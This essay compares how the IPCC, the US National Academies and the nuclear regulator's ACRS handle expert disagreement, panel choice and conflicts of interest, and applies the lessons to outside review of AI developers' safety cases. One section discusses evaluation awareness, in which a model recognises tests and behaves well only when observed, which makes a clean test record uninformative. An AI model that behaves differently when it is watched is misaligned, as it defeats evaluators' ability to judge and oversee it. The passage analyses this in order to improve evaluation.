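# How scientific panels handle expert disagreement, and which of their methods suit AI safety review

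## Three kinds of scientific panel and the disputes they face

A scientific advisory panel is a group of experts that advises a government, regulator or other body on a technical question. These questions are usually hard, so the experts often disagree, but the panel must still give useful advice. Some panels have done this for decades and have written rules for it. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence now publish arguments that their systems are safe enough to use. Outsiders have begun to check those arguments, and researchers disagree about what counts as good evidence for them. The older panels' rules are an obvious place to look for ways to handle this disagreement.

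Three bodies have documented how they work especially thoroughly: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the US nuclear regulator. They do quite different jobs and handle disagreement in quite different ways.

### Who appoints each panel and who has to listen

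The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988 to assess the science of climate change for governments. The "Panel" itself consists of government representatives, and the scientists are a separate, much larger group. The Panel elects a Bureau, whose members choose authors, largely from people nominated by governments and other organisations. The authors survey published research and run no new experiments for the assessment.

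Governments both receive IPCC reports and help finish them. Each major report has a short Summary for Policymakers, which government delegates must approve through what the procedures of the IPCC (2011) call "line by line discussion and agreement". The long chapters need only "acceptance", which involves no line-by-line negotiation. Governments don't have to act on the reports, even on statements they have approved. The principles of the IPCC (1998) require reports to be neutral on policy, and the British government's guidance for scientists, *Contributing to the IPCC*, describes them as "not prescriptive".

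A federal agency or another sponsor brings a question to the National Academies, which appoint a committee of volunteers to answer it. Independent reviewers, whose names the committee does not know, go through the draft before the sponsor may see the final report. About 6,000 experts a year volunteer for the Academies' projects. In their statement of principles, the Academies say they want each project outside government to have a sponsor or other decision maker "who can act on our advice", though the sponsor has no general duty to do so. They refuse work for which the evidence is insufficient, and they avoid projects that would require them to make value judgements.

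The ACRS has a narrower task. Companies that want to build or run a reactor apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff examine the application, and the committee gives the commissioners a second opinion. The U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation* limits the committee to fifteen members, whom the Commission appoints for four-year terms. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page, the committee is independent of the staff and reports directly to the commissioners. It gives its advice in letters, such as *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), which it addressed to the NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, in July of that year.

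The Commission need not follow such a letter, but the law imposes some related duties. For one class of application, the eCFR's *Referral to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* requires the Commission to send the committee a copy and the committee to report on the parts that concern safety. The NRC's *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* requires the Commission to answer in writing within 90 days if the committee recommends a new rule. The Commission must give reasons if it declines or delays, whereas governments have no similar duty to answer the IPCC.

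These duties have grown and shrunk with the politics of nuclear power. The NRC's *Task V.C* records that the agency's action plan after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 called for a stronger ACRS, and that in 1981 the Commission gave the committee a part in writing safety rules. In May 2025, an executive order required the NRC to cut the committee's functions to the legal minimum. Under the ACRS's *Bylaws* (2026), members now concentrate on proposed reactors and safety standards, and advise on the hazards of existing reactors only when the Commission directs them to.

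In November 2026 the NRC went further and issued a rule that narrows the committee's reviews. In the announcement, which Newsroom America ran as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), Nieh said the change would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most". The committee's own chairman, Greg Halnon, supported it. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter article *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, reports that the rule ends mandatory ACRS review of licence renewals, 85 of which are on the way, and cuts back the 90-day reply. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant adverse comments force the NRC to withdraw it. Gayed complains that the committee used to re-check work the NRC's staff had already finished. A second opinion is meant to do that, so the strength of the complaint depends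 on how often the staff's work is wrong.

### Four ways to report a disagreement

All three bodies have to turn their members' views into a document that others can use. One method is consensus wording, in which members revise a sentence until they can all accept it, and the panel issues it as its common position, or consensus finding. This is often the slowest method. A panel can also attach confidence ratings to its findings, using words such as "high" or "low" to show how well founded each one is. The IPCC bases these ratings on the evidence and on how far experts and studies agree.

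Dissent reporting records a member's disagreement with the panel's conclusion without changing that conclusion. The National Academies print a signed dissent as a minority statement, and an ACRS member may attach additional comments to the committee's letter. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts when data alone do not supply them. A panel might use it to estimate the chance that a new type of pipe will burst in its first ten years, when no pipe of that type is ten years old.

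Each method suits some disagreements better than others. Asking each panel member for a probability helps a great deal when they disagree about how likely an accident is, but not much when they disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

### What the experts are disagreeing about

A committee might have to advise on a weld in the steel vessel that holds an ageing reactor's fuel. Its members may disagree about the facts. One thinks a mark on the ultrasound scan is a crack, and another thinks it is a harmless flaw in the image. Or they may agree that there is a crack but disagree about which model or evidence to trust. Laboratory samples that spent a few months under intense radiation suggest the crack will grow quickly, while the record of similar reactors suggests it will hardly grow at all.

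Even if everyone's best estimate is that the weld will almost certainly hold until the next inspection, members can still disagree about how much proof is enough. One member will accept a calculation, and another wants a piece of the actual vessel tested first. If they agree on the proof, they may still disagree about whether it is fair that the risk falls mainly on people who live near the plant while much of the electricity goes to people who don't, which is a question of values.

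More data can settle the dispute about the crack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there is a crack ÷ chance of the evidence if there is none)

Suppose a scan shows a mark nine times in ten when there is a crack and one time in ten when there isn't. Each scan with a mark then multiplies the odds of a crack by nine. One panel member starts out thinking a crack is as likely as not, and another puts the odds at 1 to 100. After four independent scans that all show a mark, the first is more than 99.9% sure of a crack and the second is about 98.5% sure, so they nearly agree after seeing the same data.

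This works because the two members agree on how much weight to give a scan. Members who trust different models have no such agreement. If one of them thinks that intense radiation over a few months damages steel differently from weak radiation over forty years, another hundred laboratory samples won't change that member's mind. Evidence about the method itself, such as a comparison between laboratory samples and steel from a retired reactor, might settle the dispute.

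The dispute about proof is over how sure a committee should be before it approves something. A committee can approve a dangerous reactor or reject a safe one, and how sure it should be depends on how bad each mistake would be. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk. More data can change the estimated probability that the reactor is safe, but not the threshold for approving it. With enough data, though, the probability may exceed everyone's threshold, and the dispute then no longer affects the decision.

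Disagreements about values are even harder to resolve. As a crude rule, running the reactor is worthwhile if p × H is less than B, where p is the chance of an accident, H is the harm it would do and B is the benefit of the electricity. Engineers can estimate p, and doctors can estimate how many people would fall ill, but no measurement can determine how many cheaper electricity bills make up for one stranger's cancer. If p is tiny, almost any answer leads to the same decision, but otherwise two people who agree on every measurement may never agree on whether to run the reactor.

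Panels try to keep science and values apart. When the IPCC cannot reach agreement, its principles require it to record differing scientific views in the scientific document and policy differences in the record of the meeting. The separation is less clear in practice, because deciding how much proof is enough involves a value judgement.

### What AI developers' safety work consists of

AI developers face a version of the weld problem with every new model. Many publish a policy, called a safety framework, that lists the dangerous abilities they will watch for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions they will take if a model acquires one of these abilities. Most of the evidence comes from tests called evaluations, in which testers measure what a model can do, put it in situations where it could misbehave, and try to get around its safeguards.

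The developer may then write a risk report, in which it argues how large the risks from its models are. A safety case, an idea from older industries such as nuclear power, is more demanding. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The author starts with a large claim, for example that the company can safely let a model write code on the company's computers. The author then breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a critic can point to the step that fails.

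Researchers disagree about how much this is worth. Some of the doubt is about incentives, because the developer usually picks many of the tests, writes the argument and stands to make money if the answer is yes. But even if every developer were honest, it would still be unclear what the tests show.

Suppose a model goes through 1,000 tests in which it could lie, cheat or sabotage its work, and it behaves well in all of them. If it behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, this is excellent evidence that it rarely misbehaves, because a model that misbehaved 1% of the time would pass 1,000 independent tests only about once in 23,000 attempts. But a model can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it recognises every test and behaves well in response, it will have a clean record whether or not it would misbehave with real users. The ratio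 in Bayes' rule is then exactly one, so the clean record is no evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, and running more tests of the same kind would not help.

The truth for a given model may well lie in between. If it recognises nine tests in ten, only about 100 of the 1,000 tests count, and a model that misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't notice a test would pass them all about 37% of the time. The value of the tests therefore depends heavily on how often the model recognises them, which is hard to measure. One reviewer may point out that the model's written reasoning seldom mentions a test, and conclude that it seldom noticed one. Another may reply that a model can notice a test without writing that down. Both have read the same transcripts but disagree about which evidence to trust, and they need a better way of finding out when a model recognises a test.

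Even with a good answer, they might disagree about how long a developer needs a clean record before it releases a model, and about how much risk the public should bear for a useful product.

### Why reviewing one developer resembles reviewing one reactor

An outside reviewer examines a developer's safety claims but is not employed by the developer. The job is more like the ACRS's than the IPCC's, because it involves one applicant with one system and somebody is waiting to decide whether to go ahead with it. Most of the important documents come from the applicant, and some contain trade secrets. Under the ACRS's Bylaws, an applicant may check a draft letter for proprietary material and factual errors, but the committee does not seek the applicant's views on the substance.

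The IPCC works from a large published literature, but hardly any exists on an AI model finished last month. IPCC authors can also report that studies conflict and return to the question in the next assessment, years later. A reviewer who has to say whether a model is safe enough for a particular use can't wait that long.

A broader question, such as whether a type of test predicts how models behave in ordinary use, would suit an IPCC-style survey much better, because the evidence comes from many developers, and researchers can publish it. A National Academies committee could also take on the question if a sponsor asked and the Academies judged the evidence sufficient.

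Reviewing an AI developer differs from the ACRS's work, mostly in ways that make the AI reviewer's job harder. Nuclear engineers have decades of operating records. The NRC has written safety standards, so the committee does not have to invent its own threshold for each reactor. The committee is also part of a licensing system, and a company that can't run its reactor without a licence has a strong reason to give the reviewers what they need. An outside reviewer of an AI developer often works at the developer's invitation, sees what the developer agrees to show, and gives its opinion to the developer, which makes the decision.

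## Defining the question and choosing the panel

Someone has to write a panel's question before the panel can meet, and the wording can largely determine the answer. Suppose a regulator asks the committee on the ageing reactor whether there is good evidence that the weld will fail. The laboratory samples and the operating record conflict, so the members may honestly answer no. If the regulator asks instead whether there is good evidence that the weld will hold, they may also answer no. The first answer keeps the reactor running and the second shuts it down, although the evidence and the members are the same.

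Choosing the members can matter as much as defining the question. If half of a country's metallurgists trust the laboratory samples and half trust the operating record, whoever picks a panel of five can get either result without appointing anyone unqualified.

### How the National Academies set up a committee

The National Academies call the written question a statement of task. Their staff and board members work it out with the sponsor, along with the study's length and cost, and a committee of the governing board must approve it. According to an archived National Academies guide, the statement "defines and bounds the scope of the study", and the Academies use it to decide which expertise and perspectives the study committee needs. A narrow question therefore shortens the list of people who seem relevant. Members can't easily depart from a badly chosen question later, because the Academies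 ask the reviewers of each draft to check that it covers the whole task "without exceeding it".

The Academies then look for members. For a 2022 study of misinformation about science, they received over 350 nominations and named 14 people (Social Science Space, *NAS Announces Committee Studying Misinformation on Science*, 2022). They could have formed many well-qualified committees from those nominees, and some of those committees would probably have disagreed with each other.

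Appointments to National Academies committees are provisional at first, and the public has 20 calendar days to comment on them, according to the Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project* page. New members tell the Academies in confidence about possible conflicts of interest and sources of bias. The committee then discusses its composition in private at its first meeting.

The Academies distinguish a conflict of interest from a known point of view. Their policy, which Krimsky and Schwab (2017) quote in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, counts an interest as a conflict if it "could significantly impair the individual's objectivity" or could give someone an unfair competitive advantage. A metallurgist who owns a large block of shares in the reactor's operator has a conflict, while one who has argued in print for twenty years that old reactors are safe normally has only a point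 of view, which the Academies can balance by appointing someone who disagrees.

Federal law makes a similar distinction. The Academies must make their "best efforts" to keep out anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, unless they find the conflict unavoidable and promptly disclose it (statute text on GovInfo). They must also try to make the membership "fairly balanced as determined by the Academy", which leaves them to judge their own compliance. Congress passed these rules in 1997. An appeals court had just put the Academies under the general law on advisory committees, and the Academies had protested that this would compromise their independence (Goozner and Maudlin, *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at the National Academies*, 2006).

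It can be hard to tell a conflict of interest from a point of view. In *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria*, the Animal Welfare Institute complains about a committee on whether research will still need monkeys and other primates. Ten of the 13 members had used animals, often primates, in their research. The Academies flagged none of the members who make their living this way as having a conflict, but did flag two who were involved with companies that produce alternatives. A stake in a company is easier to recognise as a financial interest, but a scientist whose laboratory depends on monkeys could also lose a lot if the committee found that research no longer needs them.

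The IPCC and the ACRS leave less room to pick a panel to suit one question. Many governments help choose the IPCC's authors, so no single government could easily fill a chapter with its allies. The NRC's commissioners have more control over the ACRS because they appoint every member. But members serve for four years, so commissioners who wanted a friendlier committee would have to change it gradually. Most members are usually in place before a given application arrives, and the application largely sets the question. A standing committee may lack the best expert on an unusual design, whereas the Academies can recruit that person for each new study.

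### How often members have had undisclosed ties

The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a health advocacy group, investigated 21 Academies committees with 320 members. Goozner and Maudlin, who wrote up the results, counted a direct conflict if a member had a financial tie within the past five years to a company or industry relevant to the committee's topic. At least 56 members, or 18%, had one. They also classed at least 66 members as pro-industry, based on evidence such as their jobs, publications and court testimony, but only nine as close to environmental or public-interest groups. The Academies had disclosed members' industry ties on their website in only 46% of cases.

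The Academies objected to the definition. Their spokesman told Schmidt (*Research Issues*, 2006) that it would make qualified experts nearly impossible to recruit, and that the Academies look for current financial interests. Goozner conceded that the investigation had found no evidence that industry ties altered any conclusions, but the investigation had not assessed the quality of any report, so it was unlikely to find such evidence.

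Krimsky and Schwab examined the financial ties of the 20 people who wrote the Academies' 2016 report on genetically engineered crops. They searched publications, CVs, patent records and news articles for six kinds of tie between 2012 and 2016. Six members had at least one, and every tie was to an interest that favoured the technology. Five had research funding from companies, and five had patents or patent applications. The committee had declared that it found no conflicts among its members, but Krimsky and Schwab judged that five of the six members with ties appeared to have a conflict under the Academies' own rules.

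The National Academies (2017) replied that it was "unfair and disingenuous" to judge the committee by the critics' own idea of a conflict of interest, and that every member had complied with the official policy. The reply did not discuss any individual tie. The critics' evidence also has weaknesses. They could not see members' private investments, and most of the patents they list belong to universities or research foundations, so an inventor's own stake may be small. Both critics also had links to advocacy groups, which they disclosed.

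Krimsky and Schwab did not test whether the ties changed the report, but they noticed that the six members supplied all of the committee's expertise in plant biotechnology, plant breeding and weed science. These members may therefore have greatly influenced the chapters on those subjects, but without them the committee would have known much less.

In May 2017 the Academies began to disclose committee members' conflicts of interest in their reports and applied the same rules to their staff, according to The Scientist's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. Complaints continued, and the watchdog group POGO (2021) objected to undisclosed pharmaceutical ties on a committee that had reported on discarded drugs in February 2021. Congress had requested the study, which cost taxpayers $1.2 million. The Academies adopted a new policy in September 2021, but POGO argued that it still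 let people with problematic interests serve.

### Two climate reports in 2025

In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out to repeal its 2009 endangerment finding, the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for regulating those gases. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers known for doubting mainstream climate science, who wrote a report as the Climate Working Group. The Department of Energy released it on 29 July, the day the EPA formally proposed the repeal (Volcovici, *US federal court says Energy Dept climate group violated law*, 2026).

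The question put to the group suited the repeal. In *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026), the Environmental Defense Fund, which sued the department, quotes emails the government had to release. In one, a department official told the group that its "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the EPA's finding, and passed on the EPA team's request that the document be "DOE-branded". In another, an official sent the members the sections of the Clean Air Act that mattered most.

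The five had agreed to take part only if the government had no editorial oversight, and they wrote that the department kept its word. That may well be true, but it is not very reassuring, because the department had little need to edit them after choosing people with well-known views and telling them what to write about.

The National Academies began and funded their own assessment in response to the EPA's proposal, and released it on 17 September. Their committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger. Harvey and Waldman (2025), in *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*, compare how the two groups worked. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026) describes what court-ordered records revealed about the working group's meetings.

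| | Climate Working Group | National Academies committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | The energy secretary | The Academies |
| Members | Five, all known critics of mainstream climate science | 16, including climate scientists, health experts, engineers and people with past oil-industry ties |
| Openness | At least 18 secret meetings | Members had to disclose conflicts of interest |
| Public comment | Only after the draft came out | Before drafting, from more than 200 people and organisations |
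| Reviewers | Not named in the report | Named, including an official from the first Trump administration |

Much of Harvey and Waldman's comparison comes from a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which was also suing the department, though court records confirm the secrecy. James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, called the Academies' study a "blatant partisan act". The Academies did choose the question themselves, in the middle of a political fight and without an outside sponsor. Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, replied that Wright had picked his authors "unilaterally, without any opportunity for comment". That is a good criticism of Wright but a weak defence of the Academies. A better defence is that they took public comments early and named their reviewers.

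### What the court decided

The lawsuit relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which covers any panel, task force or "similar group" that a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice (U.S. Code, 2024). There are a few exceptions, such as committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates. Groups covered by the act must open their meetings and records to the public and have a fairly balanced membership. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025) alleged that the working group had met in secret and that Wright had chosen every member for scepticism about climate science.

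The department replied that the five had merely "assembled to exchange facts or information", which federal rules exempt. Judge William Young rejected this on the day the Academies released their report. Young explained in his *Order* (2025) that other courts had applied the exemption to loose gatherings, such as a White House programme that brought in new people every two weeks. The working group, by contrast, had a fixed membership and wrote a report recommending an approach to climate policy. Young still refused to issue an emergency order against the department, because the plaintiffs could challenge the EPA's final decision later.

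The Energy Department also argued that the case no longer mattered because it had disbanded the group. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it would stop contesting the violation, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. In his final judgment on 30 January 2026, Young declared that the Energy Department had broken the law but found that it had repaired the harm by releasing the group's records, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. He dismissed the EPA from the case for lack of persuasive evidence against it. He also declined to stop the Energy Department from using the report or keeping it online.

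The plaintiffs got the emails, but the law did not give them a better panel. The case is more useful as a guide to secrecy than to balance. Because the government gave up its defence, the two sides never fully argued over how balanced a panel has to be. Several courts have also treated "fairly balanced" as too vague for judges to enforce.

The EPA repealed the endangerment finding two weeks later anyway, on legal grounds. The agency wrote in a footnote, quoted in E&E News's *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, that it would not rely on the working group's report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters". The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Climate Brief* suggests that scientific opposition and the court's ruling had made the report a legal liability. Wright's choice of panel thus probably deprived the administration of its scientific argument, but the Academies'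 more careful process didn't prevent the repeal.

### Do established panels exclude dissenters?

The department's spokesman, Ben Dietderich, accused the plaintiffs of trying to silence scientists who had pointed out that climate science is "far from settled". His accusation has a serious argument behind it. Established panels choose people who are respected in their field, and researchers tend to respect people who agree with them. The Academies will print a committee member's dissent, but that doesn't help someone who never gets onto the committee. Appointing people with ties to industry doesn't ensure that dissenting views are represented, either. Harvey and Waldman name committee members who had worked with oil companies, but none who shared the working group's doubts.

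A panel without dissenters may have been chosen fairly if dissenters are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of qualified experts reject the mainstream view. A committee of 16 drawn at random would then have no dissenters about 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The chance that five experts drawn at random would all be dissenters is about one in 41 million, so a five-member panel made up entirely of dissenters is almost certainly not a random sample of expert opinion.

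A government that still wants to hear the best case against the mainstream view could openly commission one, name the authors from the start and ask other scientists for a reply. More than 85 scientists wrote a 459-page reply to the working group anyway. The department's defence would also be more convincing if the department had added a missing view to an existing assessment. Instead, the same spring the working group was writing its report, the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment.

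### Choosing reviewers for an AI developer

Researchers are much more evenly divided about the evidence for AI safety, so even a panel chosen in good faith can be lopsided. If half a field trusts a type of test and half doesn't, five reviewers drawn at random will include at least four from the same side about 38% of the time.

Financial ties make it harder to choose a panel, because many of the people who know how a developer trains and tests its models work for a developer, used to work for one, or get research funding from one. The IAP, a global network of science academies, warns in its conflict-of-interest policy that the most competent people often hold positions that look like conflicts, and that those positions may bring "much needed insights and expertise". It decided against rigid rules for this reason.

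The simplest option is to exclude everyone with a financial tie. This removes an obvious reason to distrust the review, but it may also remove the people most likely to notice what a developer has left out. Under this rule, the committee on genetically engineered crops would have lost all its plant breeders. A review body would also have to decide how far back to look for ties. A researcher who left a developer last year and sold all her shares has no current financial tie, but a rule covering the past five years would exclude her.

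Disclosure lets a panel keep experts who have ties to developers, and it requires few resources. However, readers still don't know how much to discount a favourable finding from someone whose laboratory gets free computing time from the developer. Disclosure also depends on experts reporting their own ties and on the review body publishing them, and the Academies' record on this is patchy.

Recusal means members sit out any review of a company that pays them. It suits a standing panel that reviews many developers, though each review loses the people who know that developer best. Employees of rival companies might have to sit out too, since they could gain from a harsh verdict. With only a few leading developers, a small panel could be left with no insiders for a review.

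A review body could instead keep members with ties and balance them with critics. Someone then has to decide what the sides are, and members may act as delegates for their side. Financial interests are also hard to balance, because there is usually more money in selling a technology than in opposing it. Krimsky and Schwab found six members with a financial interest in favour of engineered crops and none with a financial interest against them.

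A sensible compromise is to give the decision to people without current financial ties and have insiders disclose their interests and answer the panel's questions in writing. This takes longer, and the people deciding must know enough to ask good questions. It also won't help much if the developer writes the statement of task, because the choice of question can change the panel's conclusion. Reviewers who get three weeks with a model will usually say no if asked whether they found evidence of serious danger, but they might also say no if asked whether the developer had shown that the model was safe.

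## Agreeing on wording when scientists disagree

Once a panel has its question and its members, it has to write sentences that all the members can accept. When they disagree about a number, the easiest way to end the argument is to leave the number out. If the reactor committee can't agree on how fast the crack in the weld is growing, everyone on it could probably still accept "the crack may be growing". That sentence is true but nearly useless, because nobody can plan an inspection around it.

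For decades, IPCC authors have had to write about how fast Antarctica's ice could raise the sea while scientists disagreed about the answer. In 2007 they left out the part they couldn't agree on, which many of their colleagues thought was a mistake. By 2021 they had found a better way to write about the disagreement.

### How a finding gets its wording

Governments approve each report's outline before the authors start writing. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes this as an opportunity for governments to define the report's mandate and suggest questions.

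Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), lead authors then draft each chapter. Outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and governments and experts get at least eight weeks to comment on the second. Each chapter also has two to four review editors who are not among its authors. They check that the authors properly consider every substantive comment, and they must "ensure genuine controversies are reflected adequately" in the text. The authors still decide the chapter's final wording. For the physical science volume of the Fourth Assessment, published in 2007, 152 lead authors received over 30,000 written comments, according to a presentation from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research.

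Suppose a glaciologist thinks the range for sea-level rise in a draft IPCC chapter is too narrow. She can send the authors a comment that cites higher published estimates. They may widen the range, mention the higher estimates in the text or tell her why they reject them. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see how they handled her objection.

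Government delegates comment on the Summary for Policymakers in writing, then approve it line by line, consulting the authors to make sure it matches the chapters. Once governments have accepted the chapters, the authors may make substantive changes to them only to match the summary, and must list those changes in writing.

### What happens when consensus fails

Under the IPCC's principles, governments must use "all best endeavours" to reach consensus on a report. If they decide that they can't, differing views "shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Whatever the governments do, lead authors must record views that don't fit the consensus but are "nonetheless scientifically or technically valid". Review editors must ensure that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain.

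These rules protect dissenters less than they appear to, because the authors decide which views are valid. Governments may also issue a formal minority report on a summary, but Hulme notes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that they rarely do.

The rules also don't explain what to do if governments can't approve a summary at all. When the IPCC (2026) reviewed its principles, one member of its Bureau called this "a void" and asked for a contingency plan. In response to a related proposal about how to decide when reports are due, Saudi Arabia's representative and another participant said consensus was a "red line". Governments had been unable to agree on those dates for some time. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which covers UN environmental talks, reported that some wanted the main reports ready for a 2028 review of the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to read drafts.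 The principles let governments settle procedural questions under the World Meteorological Organization's regulations, which allow votes, but governments agreed instead to continue working in 2026 without a timeline.

### Why glaciologists disagree about Antarctica

The West Antarctic ice sheet contains enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. Warming affects Antarctica's ice in two opposite ways. Warmer air carries more moisture, so more snow falls on the continent and stores water that would otherwise be in the sea. But warmer seas melt the floating shelves at the edge of the ice. Losing a shelf barely raises the sea directly, because it was already floating, but shelves hold back the glaciers behind them. When a large section of the Larsen B shelf broke up in early 2002, the glaciers behind it sped up.

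Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock that lies below sea level and slopes downwards inland. If the edge of the grounded ice retreats, it ends up in deeper water, where the ice is thicker, and thicker ice flows out more quickly. Schoof (2007), in *Ice sheet grounding line dynamics*, derived a formula for a simplified ice sheet with no shelf holding it back:

flow across the edge ∝ (ice thickness at the edge)^4.75

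By this formula, if the ice at the edge is 10% thicker, about 57% more ice flows out (1.1 to the power of 4.75 is roughly 1.57). One retreat can therefore cause another, although a surviving ice shelf or a ridge in the rock may stop the process.

*Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise* (DeConto and Pollard, 2016) proposed a faster process, in which very tall ice cliffs would collapse under their own weight, one after another. It argued that with high emissions, Antarctica alone could raise sea level by more than a metre by 2100. *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice-cliff instability* (Edwards and colleagues, 2019) replied that collapsing cliffs were not needed to explain past sea levels.

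Everyone could see that some glaciers had sped up. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues) reports that some experts thought this was only decade-long noise, while many others changed their minds about the ice sheet's future. The experts disagreed about which model to trust, and more satellite pictures would help to settle that only slowly, because the ice sheet's retreat could take centuries.

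### Four assessments of the same ice

The Third Assessment of 2001 judged that West Antarctica would be stable for the century. Parts of the ice sheet then began to change much faster than the models had simulated. By the Fourth Assessment, the panel therefore knew that the old models were unreliable, but it had no good replacements.

Brysse and colleagues describe four options these authors had. They could use the old models and attach a warning. They could make several rough estimates by simpler methods and publish them all. They could give one number and call it a probable minimum. Or they could calculate the parts they understood, such as the expansion of warming seawater, and assume that ice flow would stay much as it was. They chose this last option and projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s.

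The IPCC (2007) was more open about the problem in the chapter behind this range, where it explained its assumption that the recent contribution from faster ice flow would "persist unchanged". It also calculated that if the flow grew in proportion to global warming, it would add 0.1 to 0.2 metres to the top of the range. The summary included the warning that "larger values cannot be excluded", which GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* quotes beside its chart of the projections. But the headline numbers left out any future change in ice flow, the part that worried many glaciologists most.

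By 2013, researchers had better estimates of ice flow, and the IPCC's Fifth Assessment included them. For the highest emissions, it gave a likely rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100. It said that only a collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest below sea level could push the rise substantially above this range, and, with medium confidence, that such a collapse would add no more than "several tenths of a meter" this century. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%, so up to a third of the probability could lie outside the range. Journalists nevertheless treated 0.98 metres as the worst case. Church and colleagues (2013), who had written the sea-level chapter, had to correct them in a letter to *Science*, *Sea-Level Rise by 2100*.

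The Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021, gave two projections of sea-level rise for very high emissions. The main one, a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres, included only reasonably well understood processes. The other added collapsing ice cliffs and the judgements of a group of experts, and ran from 0.63 to 1.60 metres. The report gave this second projection low confidence, but its summary for policymakers said that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out.

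| Assessment | Range for about 2100, all emissions scenarios | Treatment of rapid Antarctic ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| Third (2001) | 0.09–0.88 m | Not in the range; West Antarctica judged stable this century |
| Fourth (2007) | 0.18–0.59 m | Future speed-up not in the range; warning in the text |
| Fifth (2013) | 0.28–0.98 m | Some in the range; a collapse could add "several tenths of a meter" |
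| Sixth (2021) | 0.28–1.01 m | Separate low-confidence projection of 0.63–1.60 m for very high emissions |

The assessments use different starting dates, emissions scenarios and probability levels, so small differences between the ranges don't mean much. But the top of the range fell by almost 30 centimetres in 2007, just after scientists discovered that their models were missing something important. A reader who looked only at the numbers would have thought the risk had shrunk.

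### The experts behind the low-confidence projection

The expert judgements in the Sixth Assessment came from Bamber and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. They held two workshops in early 2018 for 22 ice-sheet experts, 13 in the United States and nine in Europe. The experts judged snowfall, meltwater and ice flow separately for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, under warming of 2°C and of 5°C by 2100. For each quantity, an expert gave a middle estimate, a low value that the truth had a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 5% chance of exceeding.

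The experts also answered test questions to which the researchers knew the answers, and the researchers gave more weight to those who did well when combining the results. They also asked whether heavy ice losses in one place would tend to go with heavy losses elsewhere. Three ice sheets are much more likely to all have heavy losses at once if those losses share a cause. Such links don't change the average total, but they make very high and very low totals more likely.

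With 5°C of warming, the combined middle estimate was that the ice sheets would add 0.51 metres to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 1.78 metres. After the researchers added seawater expansion and smaller glaciers, the middle estimate for total sea-level rise was 1.11 metres, with a 5% chance of more than 2.38 metres. With 2°C of warming, the middle estimate for the total was 0.69 metres, with a 5% chance of more than 1.26 metres.

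Comparing 2.38 metres with the top of the Sixth Assessment's main range would be unfair, because the two numbers mark different levels of probability. It is fairer to compare that range, 0.63 to 1.01 metres, with the middle two-thirds of the experts' distribution for 5°C, which ran from 0.79 to 1.74 metres. The disagreement is still large, since the experts' middle estimate is higher than the top of the IPCC's range.

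The experts could still have been wrong. People who have read the same papers can share the same mistake, and the alarming work on ice cliffs was recent when they met. Morlighem and colleagues (2024) later simulated the Thwaites glacier in West Antarctica and found that it may not be vulnerable to runaway cliff collapse this century. Giving the experts' view its own projection was therefore sensible. A planner building a nuclear power station on the coast can use the higher numbers, while one resurfacing a seaside car park can probably ignore them.

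### Does the search for consensus understate risk?

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty from the IPCC more than they needed agreement. In extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, they point out that the summary of the Third Assessment gave a number for West Antarctica's possible long-term contribution to sea level rise, while the summary of the Fourth didn't mention West Antarctica. They also describe an earlier case in which scientists assessing the ozone layer played down some chemical reactions that were missing from nearly all their models. Those reactions turned out to be the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole.

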